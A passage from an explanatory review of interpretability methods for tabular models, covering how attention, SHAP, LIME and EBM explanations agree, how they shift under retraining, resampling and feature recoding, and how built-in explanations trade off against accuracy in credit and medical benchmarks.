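| Diabetic eye disease | 9.9 / 0.043 | 11.4 / 0.013 | 20.1 / 0.002 | 6.1 / 0.001 |
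| Breast cancer | 9.9 / 0.042 | 13.9 / 0.008 | 28.4 / 0.018 | 6.2 / 0.000 |
| Early diabetes | 10.0 / 0.067 | 8.9 / 0.000 | 20.5 / 0.000 | 11.5 / 0.020 |

TabNet classified poorly on the breast cancer data, but its explanations there were steady and short. It did no better on the early diabetes data, where its explanations were longer and less steady than SHAP's.

The counts are not quite comparable across methods. With a lower cut-off of 1%, LIME used exactly ten features on every dataset, which suggests a fixed limit. At the same cut-off, the EBM averaged 56 entries per patient for breast cancer, even though the table has 30 columns, because its list includes pairs of features. SHAP's list has no pairs, so it cannot have more entries than the table has columns. TabNet's count depends partly on its sparsity settings, and *InterpreTabNet* reports that encouraging sparsity more strongly makes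 the masks easier to read but reduces accuracy.

The noise test has a similar weakness. Qureshi and colleagues added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every column, whatever its unit. This barely changes an age of 60, but some measurements in the breast cancer table are only about 0.1, so the same noise can shift them noticeably. That may be why the EBM, whose curves change in steps, was least steady there. A tree that splits a yes-or-no symptom, coded as 0 or 1, at 0.5 is unaffected, so its explanation cannot change. The attributions are also on different scales, since a mask weight is a share of attention and a SHAP value for the forest is a change in probability.

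LIME changed more than SHAP on every dataset, and this comparison is sounder because both explained the same forest in the same units. However, some of LIME's change may come from its random sampling rather than the noise. The researchers acknowledge that none of the scores measures how an explanation would respond to a realistic difference between patients.

#### Rules from Anchors

On the breast cancer data, each Anchors rule had only about two conditions and covered about a fifth of the patients. The forest made the same prediction for 99% of the rows that fitted a given rule. The eye-disease data was much harder. When the researchers asked for 99% precision, the average rule had 17 conditions, covered 1% of patients and reached only 96% precision.

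The rules also changed a lot under noise. On the breast cancer data, about 70% of the features differed between the rules with and without noise. This may be partly due to how Anchors divides the values. Some of its rules for the early diabetes data include conditions like "polyuria ≤ 0.00", meaning that the patient does not urinate excessively. Noise turns a zero into a slightly positive number about half the time, and the condition then fails even though the patient is the same.

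Qureshi and colleagues illustrate the instability with a pair of rules that cannot be correct as printed. The rule before noise is added requires an age of at most 47.5, and the rule after requires an age above 58. Noise of this size would change a patient's age by a few hundredths of a year, so the two rules cannot both fit the same patient.

#### Sensible features from a failed model

The researchers also compared the most important features overall with the medical literature. For breast cancer, SHAP, the EBM and TabNet all highlighted the shape, size and texture of the cells, as specialists would expect. But this TabNet model got most of its predictions wrong, and a doctor who looked only at its list of features would have had no reason to doubt it. The agreement of the other two methods would have added to the doctor's false confidence, because they were explaining models that worked.

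### Credit and fraud

No published study appears to report how closely attention and SHAP agree for the same credit or fraud model. Two works come closest. In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Mollo trained TabNet to predict loan defaults, examined its masks in detail and compared the model with boosted trees and logistic regression. *Explainable credit risk modeling with hybrid tabular deep learning* combines an FT-Transformer with TabNet and provides both SHAP attributions and attention maps.

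A lender that uses an attention model would have to run the comparison on its own data. Results from other fields are a poor substitute because a lender's table often contains many related columns, such as loan grade, interest rate and income. The TabPFN experiment suggests that such columns can change places in both rankings while the predictions stay accurate. With KernelSHAP, explaining 500 applicants at 200,000 model runs each takes 100 million runs, which is practical for a small network. A version of SHAP designed for neural networks needs far fewer.

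### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

If the attention and SHAP rankings come from the same model and put the same feature first, the model probably depends on that feature. The two calculations are different enough that an accidental match is unlikely in a table with many features. In TabNet, however, a feature with an attention weight of zero at every step will usually have a small SHAP value as well, so agreement about which features are unimportant is less informative than agreement about the order of the important ones.

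Agreement between attention and SHAP does not show that the model is accurate. If they agree on the average ranking of features, as in the liver-cancer study, that also does not establish that they agree on the reasons for one patient's score.

When the rankings differ, the first things to check are the models, the SHAP software, the signs and the grouping of features. If a difference remains, its direction suggests possible causes. A feature with little attention but a large SHAP value may steer the network's attention to other features, as the diabetes flag did in an earlier example, or it may affect the output through the vectors of other features. A feature with much attention but a SHAP value near zero may carry information that later layers cancel out, or the SHAP value may be misleading because a main effect and an interaction happen to offset each other.

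The replacement test from the previous section can usually decide between these possibilities. In the liver-cancer study, the researchers could apply it to age and platelet count in the 201 test patients. Trying 100 substitute values per patient for each feature would take about 40,000 runs of a small model. If replacing age changes the predictions more than replacing platelet count does, SHAP's ranking of age above platelets was correct.

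This test somewhat favours SHAP, because marginal SHAP also substitutes values from other people. Katakam's slopes similarly favoured a method based on slopes. But for a doctor or applicant who wants to know what the score depends on, a change in the score is the relevant evidence. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because if one is wrong, the average would be partly wrong too.

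## How explanations change when a model is retrained

Hospitals and lenders retrain their models as new records arrive, and a retrained model can make the same predictions with a different explanation. The simplest case is a table that contains one measurement twice. Suppose a hospital's table lists creatinine in two identical columns, x₁ and x₂, and the log-odds of readmission rise by 2 for each unit. These three linear models fit equally well:

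| Coefficients | Contribution of x₁ at a level of 1 | Contribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose two features have the same value for every patient, and three linear models give them coefficients of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). All three models give each patient the same score but divide it differently between the features. Each list of contributions is exact for its own model, so an intrinsic explanation can be perfectly faithful and still arbitrary. Details of the training determine which model is produced. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients selects (1, 1), because 1² + 1² is less than 2². A penalty on their absolute values doesn't distinguish between the models, because the values add up to 2 in all three, so the result depends on how the software searches for a solution.

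Marginal SHAP divides the credit as the coefficients do in each of the three models, except that it measures from the average level. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the two columns in all three models, because each column can be worked out from the other. Its explanation therefore stays the same after retraining, but if one column contains a typing error, it can't show whether the error affects the score.

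Exact copies of a feature are rare in real tables, but near copies are common, such as the radius, perimeter and area of a cell. An explanation can also change for reasons other than retraining. The explainer may draw a new random sample while the model stays the same, or the developer may code a feature differently. To find the cause, one has to vary the sample, the training run and the coding separately.

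### Jaccard overlap and Kendall's tau

The top-k Jaccard overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the top three features are income, missed payments and age in one run, and income, missed payments and loan amount in the next, the lists share two of four features, so the overlap is 0.5. The order within each list doesn't affect the overlap.

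Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four features form six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of the first two features, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping only the last two features also gives 0.67, though few readers would notice that swap.

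The model with the most stable full feature ranking after retraining may not have the most stable top features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across retrained models. The linear model had the most stable full ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76. Most of the changes in their rankings were among features that hardly mattered. A neural network's top-five overlap was only 0.38.

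### A new sample for the same model

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, with a different set of 100 background rows each time. For an FT-Transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, a table of 45,000 borrowers and ten features, two runs ranked different features first for the same borrower in 43% of comparisons. The explanations were much steadier on two small tables, about German loans and diabetes, where each person's usual top feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs.

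Even there, some explanations changed completely. One applicant in the German data received a confident prediction of bad credit. In the first run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

The SHAP values changed very little between runs. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the paper's reference level, measured by the distance between their lists of SHAP values. The rankings changed because several features had nearly equal values. If missed payments has a value of 0.031 and debt has 0.030, a tiny sampling error is enough to reverse their order, and a refusal letter that gives only the top reasons can then list a different one.

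More background rows reduce the sampling error but take longer. With 100 rows, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. A common shortcut replaces the background data with a few cluster averages, which makes repeated runs agree much better. But Hwang and colleagues found that for a decision tree on the same credit table, the top three features differed from those for the full background by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. The averages define a different value function, so repeated runs can agree with each other and still differ from the full-background result.

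Path-dependent TreeSHAP and the terms of an EBM involve no such sampling. For them, only retraining and recoding remain as sources of change.

### Retrained boosted trees

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, using the same settings but different random seeds. The models predicted defaults about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 columns by total absolute SHAP value.

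The top two ranks rarely changed. The credit limit came first in 96 models, and a two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. Lower ranks varied more. The amount paid in August had the fifth-best average rank but was in the top five in only 51 models, and one column in the middle of the list ranged from 15th to 61st.

Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98. A bank that reported only this number would miss the changes in which feature ranked fifth. Lin and Wang advise lenders to check a high-ranking but unstable feature more carefully before using it in a notice to customers. They studied only global rankings, and the reasons given to a single applicant could vary more.

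Medical measurements are often strongly correlated. In a widely used breast cancer table with 30 features, 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, repeated a standard procedure 50 times on the same split of this table. Each time, they trained 30 XGBoost models with different settings, kept the best one and ranked its features by SHAP. The Spearman correlation between the rankings from two repetitions averaged only 0.38. Selecting the best of 200 models did not make the rankings more consistent. Some of this variation comes from the winning models' settings, which could differ, and not only from the seed.

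Caraker and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the way boosting works. The first tree has to split on radius, perimeter or area, and tiny numerical differences determine which. Later trees fit the remaining errors, and they argue that these errors slightly favour the feature chosen first, so its advantage grows. They tested this on simulated data with correlations of 0.9 within groups of features. One model with about 15,000 trees gave less stable rankings than the average of separately trained models with the same total number of trees (0.94 against 0.98). The gap is small, but it is in the predicted direction and widened as the correlation increased. EBMs take small steps on each feature in turn, partly to avoid giving one feature this early advantage.

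*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. With the duplicate columns, for example, a complete ranking has to put one column above the other. A faithful one puts x₁ first for the model (2, 0) and x₂ first for (0, 2), so it changes when retraining replaces one model with the other. The solution is to declare a tie. In one of the paper's experiments, 50 models were trained on the same rows with different seeds, and they disagreed about the order of 23% of feature pairs often enough to meet the paper's criterion for instability.

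### Retrained attention models

Attention rankings can change even when the features are not copies of each other. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, the paper that introduced a method called XTab, generated a table with ten features. Feature 6 determines the label in 45% of the rows, feature 1 in 35% and feature 2 in 20%, and the other seven are noise. They trained TabNet ten times with different seeds:

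| Top three features in TabNet's masks | Runs |
|---|---|
| 6, 1, 2 (the expected order) | 4 |
| The right three in another order | 3 |
| A noise feature in third place | 3 |

Accuracy was above 99.6% in every run, so it didn't reveal the differences between runs. The masks that ranked feature 1 above feature 6 may have been faithful, because a network doesn't have to weight features by how many rows they govern. The masks that ranked a noise feature third are harder to defend. A network that ignored feature 2 would have to guess the label for a fifth of the rows and could reach only about 90% accuracy. The networks in these runs must therefore have used feature 2, yet their masks ranked it below noise.

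Wa, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, proposed a stability score called InterpreStability. A developer trains several models, calculates the Pearson correlation between the feature importances of each pair, and converts each correlation to a weight:

| Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
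| 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Below 0 | 0 |

The published scores for TabNet are the averages of these weights. If every correlation exceeds 0.9, the score is the average correlation instead.

Wa and colleagues trained nine TabNets at each of three sample sizes, using the same Taiwanese credit data as Lin and Wang. The scores were 0.45 with 2,333 accounts, 0.47 with 5,000 and 0.59 with 10,000. No two TabNets had a correlation above 0.9 at any size, and with 10,000 accounts only 27% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Their modified TabNet scored slightly higher, between 0.52 and 0.63.

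InterpreStability is a coarse measure. It gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.89 the same weight, but an increase from 0.69 to 0.71 raises the weight by a third. Pearson correlation also depends heavily on the largest values, so two models that agree on one dominant feature can score well even if they disagree about all the others.

Researchers had noticed the problem earlier in text networks. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019), 40% to 60% of the most important words differed, on average, between networks trained with different seeds. Hospital notes about diabetes were among the least stable cases. Gradient and LIME explanations varied similarly, which suggests that the networks themselves had changed, not only their attention weights. These results come from older, small text networks, so the percentages do not carry over to tabular models.

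Tabular foundation models don't need retraining, but their attention still depends on the labelled rows the user supplies. This is why TabOmics ranked genes differently for different subsets of patients.

### The same feature in another form

The way a categorical feature is coded can change an explanation without changing any prediction. Suppose a logistic regression for loan defaults has an intercept of −2.0 and adds 0 for renters, −0.2 for people with a mortgage and −0.4 for outright owners. If the developer makes owners the reference group instead, the intercept becomes −2.4 and the model adds 0.4 for renters, 0.2 for people with a mortgage and 0 for owners. An owner scores −2.4 in both versions, but home ownership contributes −0.4 in the first and 0 in the second. Shifting each term so that it averages zero, as EBMs do, removes this difference.

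Other changes in how features are coded also alter the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) trained XGBoost to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000, then grouped age into five or ten ranges, retrained the model and recalculated SHAP values. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

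They also merged race categories. When the table distinguished only Asian people from everyone else, the average SHAP value of race fell considerably. The drop may be faithful, because the new model received less information about race. But an auditor should not conclude that the model now treats Black and white people more alike, since other columns may still carry the same information.

Splitting a feature into many columns has the opposite problem, because each column gets only part of the feature's importance. Lin and Wang split each month's repayment status into several yes-or-no columns, so September's status took up ten of their 79 columns, while the credit limit had one. The credit limit's first place therefore depends partly on this coding, and September's status might rank higher if its ten columns were counted together.

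### A range instead of a number

Because many models fit about equally well, some researchers describe a feature's importance over all of them. They call this group the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) explains, it contains every model whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

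L(f) is the average error of model f, usually on validation data, and f* is the best model. A feature's model class reliance is the range from its lowest to its highest importance over this set.

Suppose the coefficients of the duplicate columns can't be negative. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ can then each be anything from 0 to 2, but they always add up to 2. A useful report would give 2 as the effect of creatinine and state that the data don't determine how to divide it between the columns. Reporting only the two ranges would wrongly suggest that creatinine might not matter at all.

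The range of a feature's importance depends on ε and on which kinds of model the researcher includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) scaled importance from 0 (unimportant) to 1 (most important). Among nearly equally good decision trees, the importance of a feature about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1, with most values near 0 or 1. In a set that also included other types of model, most values were between 0.25 and 0.6.

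The full range is hard to find because retraining with new seeds samples only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. The 15th-to-61st range in Lin and Wang's experiment may therefore understate the possible variation. For small decision trees, researchers can list a large part of the set of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings from the best tree alone with rankings from 10,000 good trees. Kendall's tau was 0.71 on a diabetes table but −0.22 on the "bank" table. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised it to 0.89 and 0.64, so a modest number of models may be enough to make the ranking much more representative.

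### Averaging and error bars

Averaging explanations over several models is the most common remedy. Caraker and colleagues train 200 XGBoost models and restrict each tree to a random subset of the columns, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. They discard the less accurate models, select up to 30 that differ in the features they use, and average their SHAP values. On the breast cancer table, this raised the correlation between repetitions from 0.38 to 0.93. Simply averaging over models that differed only in their seeds achieved most of this improvement, raising the correlation to 0.86.

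If a lender scores applicants with one XGBoost model but averages SHAP values over 30 models, the reasons in a refusal letter come mostly from models that never scored the application. The lender can avoid this by basing its decisions on the average of the 30 models' scores. By the additivity axiom, the averaged marginal SHAP values are then exactly the SHAP values of that average score, provided that every calculation uses the same background data and scale. However, the lender then has to run, monitor and document 30 models.

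An average also hides disagreement between models. If half the models have coefficients (2, 0) and half have (0, 2), the average explanation is (1, 1), which matches none of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) recommends checking whether the explanations cluster around a single pattern before summarising them as variation around an average. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption in their simulations, which scored accuracy against a target that divides credit equally within each correlated group. This favours methods that spread credit. If only one of two correlated blood tests affects the outcome, an equal split is stable but wrongly credits the other test with half the effect.

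Averaging does not remove the effect of new data either. Caraker and colleagues trained models on every combination of seven simulated datasets and seven training seeds. For single models, the seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data for 38%. After averaging, the seed's share fell to 16% and the data's rose to 74%. In absolute terms, the variation due to the data shrank by only about a third, so a bank that retrains every year should still expect some of the reasons it gives for its decisions to change.

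Each term in an EBM is already an average over the outer bags, so the explanation remains exact. But the error bars are computed separately for each curve. If half the bags assign an effect to x₁ and the other half assign it to x₂, both bars will be wide, even though the sum of the two terms is the same in every bag. A doctor could conclude that the effect of creatinine is uncertain when the only uncertainty is how that effect is divided between columns. Plotting the sum of the related terms with its own error bars would distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) similarly averages curves from other kinds of models over the Rashomon set and draws a band around them, but also for one feature at a time.

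For attention, Uçar and Hajiramezanali average the parameters of the small networks that produce the masks. The averaged network ranked the three informative features correctly in all ten repetitions. But the final model combines this averaged mask with a newly trained one to make its predictions, so the published ranking, which uses only the averaged mask, leaves out part of the calculation. They also warn that the averaged mask is biased towards features that matter globally, which makes it a poor way to explain a prediction for one patient. For text models, *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead trained replacement attention weights to resist small disturbances while keeping much of the original top-k list. If the original list was unfaithful, the replacement may preserve the error.

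The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, which lets an auditor reproduce an explanation exactly but leaves it just as arbitrary. Explanations of the model with coefficients (2, 0) will always attribute the prediction to x₁, without showing that another seed would have led them to attribute it to x₂.

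## Whether built-in explanation costs accuracy

The main argument for training a black box and explaining it afterwards is that it predicts better. If an EBM predicts just as well, a hospital gains little from a model it can explain only approximately. If the EBM predicts worse, the hospital gets exact explanations but misses more diagnoses.

In the 2019 journal version of the paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin argued that building in the explanation usually doesn't reduce accuracy. Rudin wrote that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, complex models such as boosted trees often don't perform significantly better than much simpler ones such as logistic regression. When many different models fit about equally well (a Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin added that a readable model helps developers find errors in the data, and that fixing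 those errors can improve accuracy more than switching to a more flexible model.

Others argue that flexible models are still usefully more accurate. Thielmann and colleagues write that modern additive models outperform classical ones but often lag behind XGBoost and the FT-Transformer. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about how large a difference in accuracy must be to matter.

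### EBMs in the benchmarks

TabArena, the benchmark mentioned in the first section, rates methods with the Elo system from chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means that the higher-rated method should win about 91% of comparisons, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. These are some of the ratings in the benchmark's original paper, *TabArena* (2025), for methods whose settings the researchers tuned and whose best versions they combined:

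| Method | Elo | Average room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |

LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM implies it should win on about 80% of datasets. The last column compares each method's error with that of the best method on the same dataset. Suppose the best method on a yes-or-no task has an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.850, which is an error of 0.150. At these average rates, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.836 and the EBM about 0.825.

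A combination of several EBMs is also harder to explain than one EBM. If the software averages their probabilities, the terms no longer add up exactly in log-odds. The best single EBM was rated 1,236 and the best single LightGBM 1,450, so the gap between single models was similar.

Foundation models have since moved well ahead of both boosted trees and EBMs. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from October 2026, which had 99 entries. Kumo-Tabular led with 1,957 points. TabPFN-3.5 was fourth with 1,859, though it had ranked first of 89 entries in its developer's own report. The best LightGBM entry had 1,411 points and the best XGBoost entry 1,359. No EBM was among the top 39 entries, which all scored at least 1,338. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an undated summary on a tracking website, puts the EBM about 160 points behind LightGBM.

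Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 547 points, which implies that it should win about 96% of the time. A developer who chooses an EBM today therefore gives up more accuracy, compared with the best available model, than in 2025. Foundation models also lead in lending. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that Seldon, a foundation model with 1,904 points, ranks in the top three on six of TabArena's eight finance datasets and first on the German loan data.

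The lead looks smaller on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that includes test rows from later periods and from groups absent in training. On its 98 classification datasets, Cheng and colleagues list Kumo-Tabular 262 points ahead of LightGBM, which implies that it wins on about 82% of them. BeyondArena has no EBM, but it includes linear models, the simplest kind in Rudin's comparison. The best linear entry was 194 points behind LightGBM and should lose to it about three times in four.

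The EBM did better in a smaller comparison by Thielmann and colleagues, who tuned every model. On four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the AUC of an EBM with pair terms was within 0.002 of XGBoost's. It was higher on two, lower on one and equal on the other. Results varied more on datasets with numerical outcomes. On California house prices, the EBM's mean squared error was 0.194, against 0.159 for XGBoost, but on another dataset the EBM had the lower error. On a third, labelled K8, the EBM's error was 0.409, while a model that can use interactions among any number of features reached 0.108. An additive model with only pair terms cannot represent interactions among three or more features, however much data it has.

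These results are compatible with TabArena's because Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much. A model that is better by 0.001 on every dataset would have a very high rating, even though the difference would be too small to matter to most hospitals.

### Screening for heart attacks

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test on medical data in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used the 2022 edition of an annual American telephone health survey. Of the 442,067 respondents with a usable answer, 5.7% said they had at some time been diagnosed with a heart attack. The task was to identify these people from their other answers.

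Dozens of earlier studies of this survey had reported an AUC near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected that two of the 39 features revealed the outcome, a problem known as target leakage. The two features were a chest scan and an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. Both are often consequences of a heart attack or of the care that follows it, so they would not be available to a tool for finding undiagnosed patients.

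They trained ten models with and without the two features, on five random splits of the data:

| Model | AUC with all 39 features | AUC without the two leaking features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Logistic regression with smooth curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| LightGBM | 0.8925 | 0.8428 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
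| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| Conventional neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. All ten models then had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440, so the choice of features mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. Data preparation also mattered more than the choice of model. Adding artificial heart-attack cases to balance the training data, a common practice in this field, lowered the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809.

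Before running the models, the researchers decided that a difference of less than 0.005 would be too small to matter. By that standard, the EBM was non-inferior to all nine alternatives, with and without the leaking features. It also performed well on 430,755 respondents from the 2023 survey, where its AUC was 0.8395 and TabICL's was 0.8411. For this test the researchers used a version with 34 features, because the survey had dropped some questions, and did not retrain it.

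This is good evidence for Rudin's claim on this task, but the task was easy for simple models. All the models were within the 0.005 margin, and even logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best. Curves and interactions hardly improved any model, so the EBM could lose little accuracy by restricting them. The result does not show that an EBM would match the others on data like K8. The two foundation models were also older than the current leaders, and TabPFN v2 used samples of 10,000 rows instead of the full training set.

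The models differed far more in speed. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor, TabICL took 1,154 seconds and TabPFN v2 took 643. The researchers ran both with default settings and did not try to speed them up. TabICL's time averages 13 milliseconds per person, which would not delay a doctor with one patient but adds up when a health service rescores a whole population.

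An EBM's terms can also add up exactly to a score that gives the wrong probability. The researchers gave heart-attack cases extra weight when they trained the EBM and the other conventional models, which made the predicted risks much too high. They then corrected the probabilities without changing the ranking of patients. After a correction like this, the EBM's terms still add up to its original score, but not to the log-odds of the risk that the doctor sees. Training the EBM without the extra weight avoided most of the error.

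#### Editing the terms for sex

The researchers set a threshold that would detect about 85% of past heart attacks overall. In one test, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over the five splits, and XGBoost's gap was almost the same.

Because the EBM is a set of tables, the researchers could edit its terms for sex directly, including the pair terms that combined sex with age, general health or smoking. In this table, specificity is the share of people without a past heart attack whom the model correctly leaves unflagged:

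| Change to the EBM | Detection gap (points) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 67.9% |
| Halve the sex terms | 4.1 | 67.0% |
| Delete the sex terms | 4.3 | 64.8% |
| Edit the sex terms and adjust the intercept for each sex | 1.0 | 66.4% |
| Keep the model but use a separate threshold for each sex | 1.3 | 66.3% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' figures show that deleting the terms removed two-thirds of the disparity. A gap of 4.3 points remained because other features differ between men and women. The paper's conclusion that these other features account for most of the disparity is inconsistent with those figures.

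The intercept adjustment closed most of the remaining gap. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of everyone of one sex, which has the same effect as moving that group's threshold. If the threshold is a log-odds of 0 and women get an extra 0.4, a woman at −0.3 moves to 0.1 and the model flags her. A threshold of −0.4 for women would have flagged her too. As expected, separate thresholds worked about as well, and they also reduced XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points. The EBM's advantage is that a reviewer can see which terms changed and undo the edit, not that it can be made fairer than XGBoost.

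Closing the gap also increased the difference between men and women in the share of flagged people who had really had a heart attack, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

#### Comparing SHAP and LIME with the EBM's own importances

An EBM's global importances follow directly from its terms, so the researchers used them as an answer key for post-hoc methods. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

| Method | Model explained | Agreement with the EBM's importances |
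|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | The EBM | 0.724 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | The EBM | 0.870 |
| LIME | The EBM | About 0.63 |

The 37 features form 666 pairs. A tau of 0.884 means that about 39 pairs are in the wrong order, compared with about 125 for LIME. LIME's top ten features had an overlap score of 0.45 with the EBM's, so the two lists shared about six features.

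The TreeSHAP result is an imperfect measure of error because it describes XGBoost, which may divide importance differently among related features, such as general health and days of poor physical health.

KernelSHAP and LIME did explain the EBM itself, but even exact SHAP values could rank features differently from the EBM's own terms, because SHAP splits each pair term between its two features. KernelSHAP's agreement with those terms rose steadily with more samples, so part of its shortfall was sampling error, but the study does not separate this error from the effect of splitting. Repeating the test on an EBM without pair terms could separate the two, because exact SHAP values would then match the model's own contributions.

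LIME's low score is harder to attribute to sampling error, since more samples did not improve it. But LIME measures effects relative to similar people rather than the average person, so it was partly measuring a different quantity. All these figures concern global rankings, so they do not show how often SHAP or LIME would give the wrong reasons for an individual patient's prediction.

### Transformers with a curve for each feature

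Some researchers try to design networks that provide both accuracy and built-in explanation. One such network, the NAMformer from Thielmann and colleagues, adds one curve per feature to the output of a transformer. It turns each feature into a vector, which a small one-layer network converts into that feature's contribution. The transformer combines all the vectors into one more number, which covers every kind of interaction between features.

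Without a further constraint, the transformer could produce the whole prediction by itself, leaving the curves meaningless. The software therefore leaves out randomly chosen terms during training, so each curve has to be useful when others are missing.

The NAMformer's AUC was within 0.003 of XGBoost's on the four binary classification datasets. On California house prices, its error was 0.173, compared with 0.159 for XGBoost and 0.194 for the EBM. When the researchers gave the NAMformer the same settings as an ordinary FT-Transformer, they found no significant difference between the two, so adding the curves did not significantly reduce the transformer's accuracy.

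The guarantee for the curves is weaker than an EBM's. Thielmann and colleagues prove that each curve should differ from the average outcome among people with a given value of the feature by at most twice the model's overall error, which is a loose limit. The proof also relies on training rounds in which every term except one curve is dropped, and on an assumption about how errors spread over the rounds. The researchers dropped terms at a rate of 10%. If the software drops each term independently, a model with eight features would keep only a given curve in about one in 100 million rounds.

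Their simulations are better evidence. They generated outcomes from known curves plus a strong interaction among all the features, and measured how much of the variation in the true curves each model recovered. One version of the NAMformer recovered an average of 72% to 92%, depending on the number of features. The EBM recovered 80% with three features but only 33% with nine.

Even an accurate curve describes an average over people, so a doctor who needs the reasons for one patient's score would still need another method to explain the transformer's number. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs only a curve for each feature. Its contributions add up to the whole prediction, but it leaves out the interactions that the NAMformer's transformer provides.

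### Networks that output Shapley values

A model can also use SHAP values to calculate its prediction. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) presents ViaSHAP, a neural network that outputs one number per feature. The prediction is the sum of these numbers, converted to a probability if necessary.

An exact sum does not by itself make the numbers useful, so ViaSHAP trains on two errors at once. The first is the ordinary prediction error. For the second, the software picks a random set of features S, replaces the others with baseline values, runs the network again and computes

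(f(x with only S known) − f(baseline) − Σ φᵢ)²

where the sum covers the features in S. Suppose the network gives an applicant 0.5 for income, −0.2 for age and 0.3 for a missed payment, and its output for the baseline is 0. If only income and age are known, the output should be 0.3. If it is 0.4, the network incurs a penalty of 0.01. This is KernelSHAP's regression, moved from the explanation stage into training.

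Alkhatib and colleagues tested four versions on 25 datasets. The best version uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for every connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank by AUC of all the models, but its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. All the models had default settings, and tuning might have changed the order. The versions built from conventional networks ranked below every competitor, so the accuracy depends on the type of network. The same Kolmogorov–Arnold network did significantly worse without the second error.

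The sum is exact by construction, but the individual values are exact Shapley values only if training reaches the lowest possible error, which is not guaranteed. In practice, they were close to the values from a long run of KernelSHAP.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) builds the same idea into ShapPFN, a small foundation model that users don't have to train. It outputs a base value for the whole table and one contribution per feature. Unknown features get values from random rows, so the contributions are meant to match marginal SHAP values.

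| Model | Average AUC on 45 datasets |
|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.872 |
| Random forest | 0.851 |
| ShapPFN | 0.848 |
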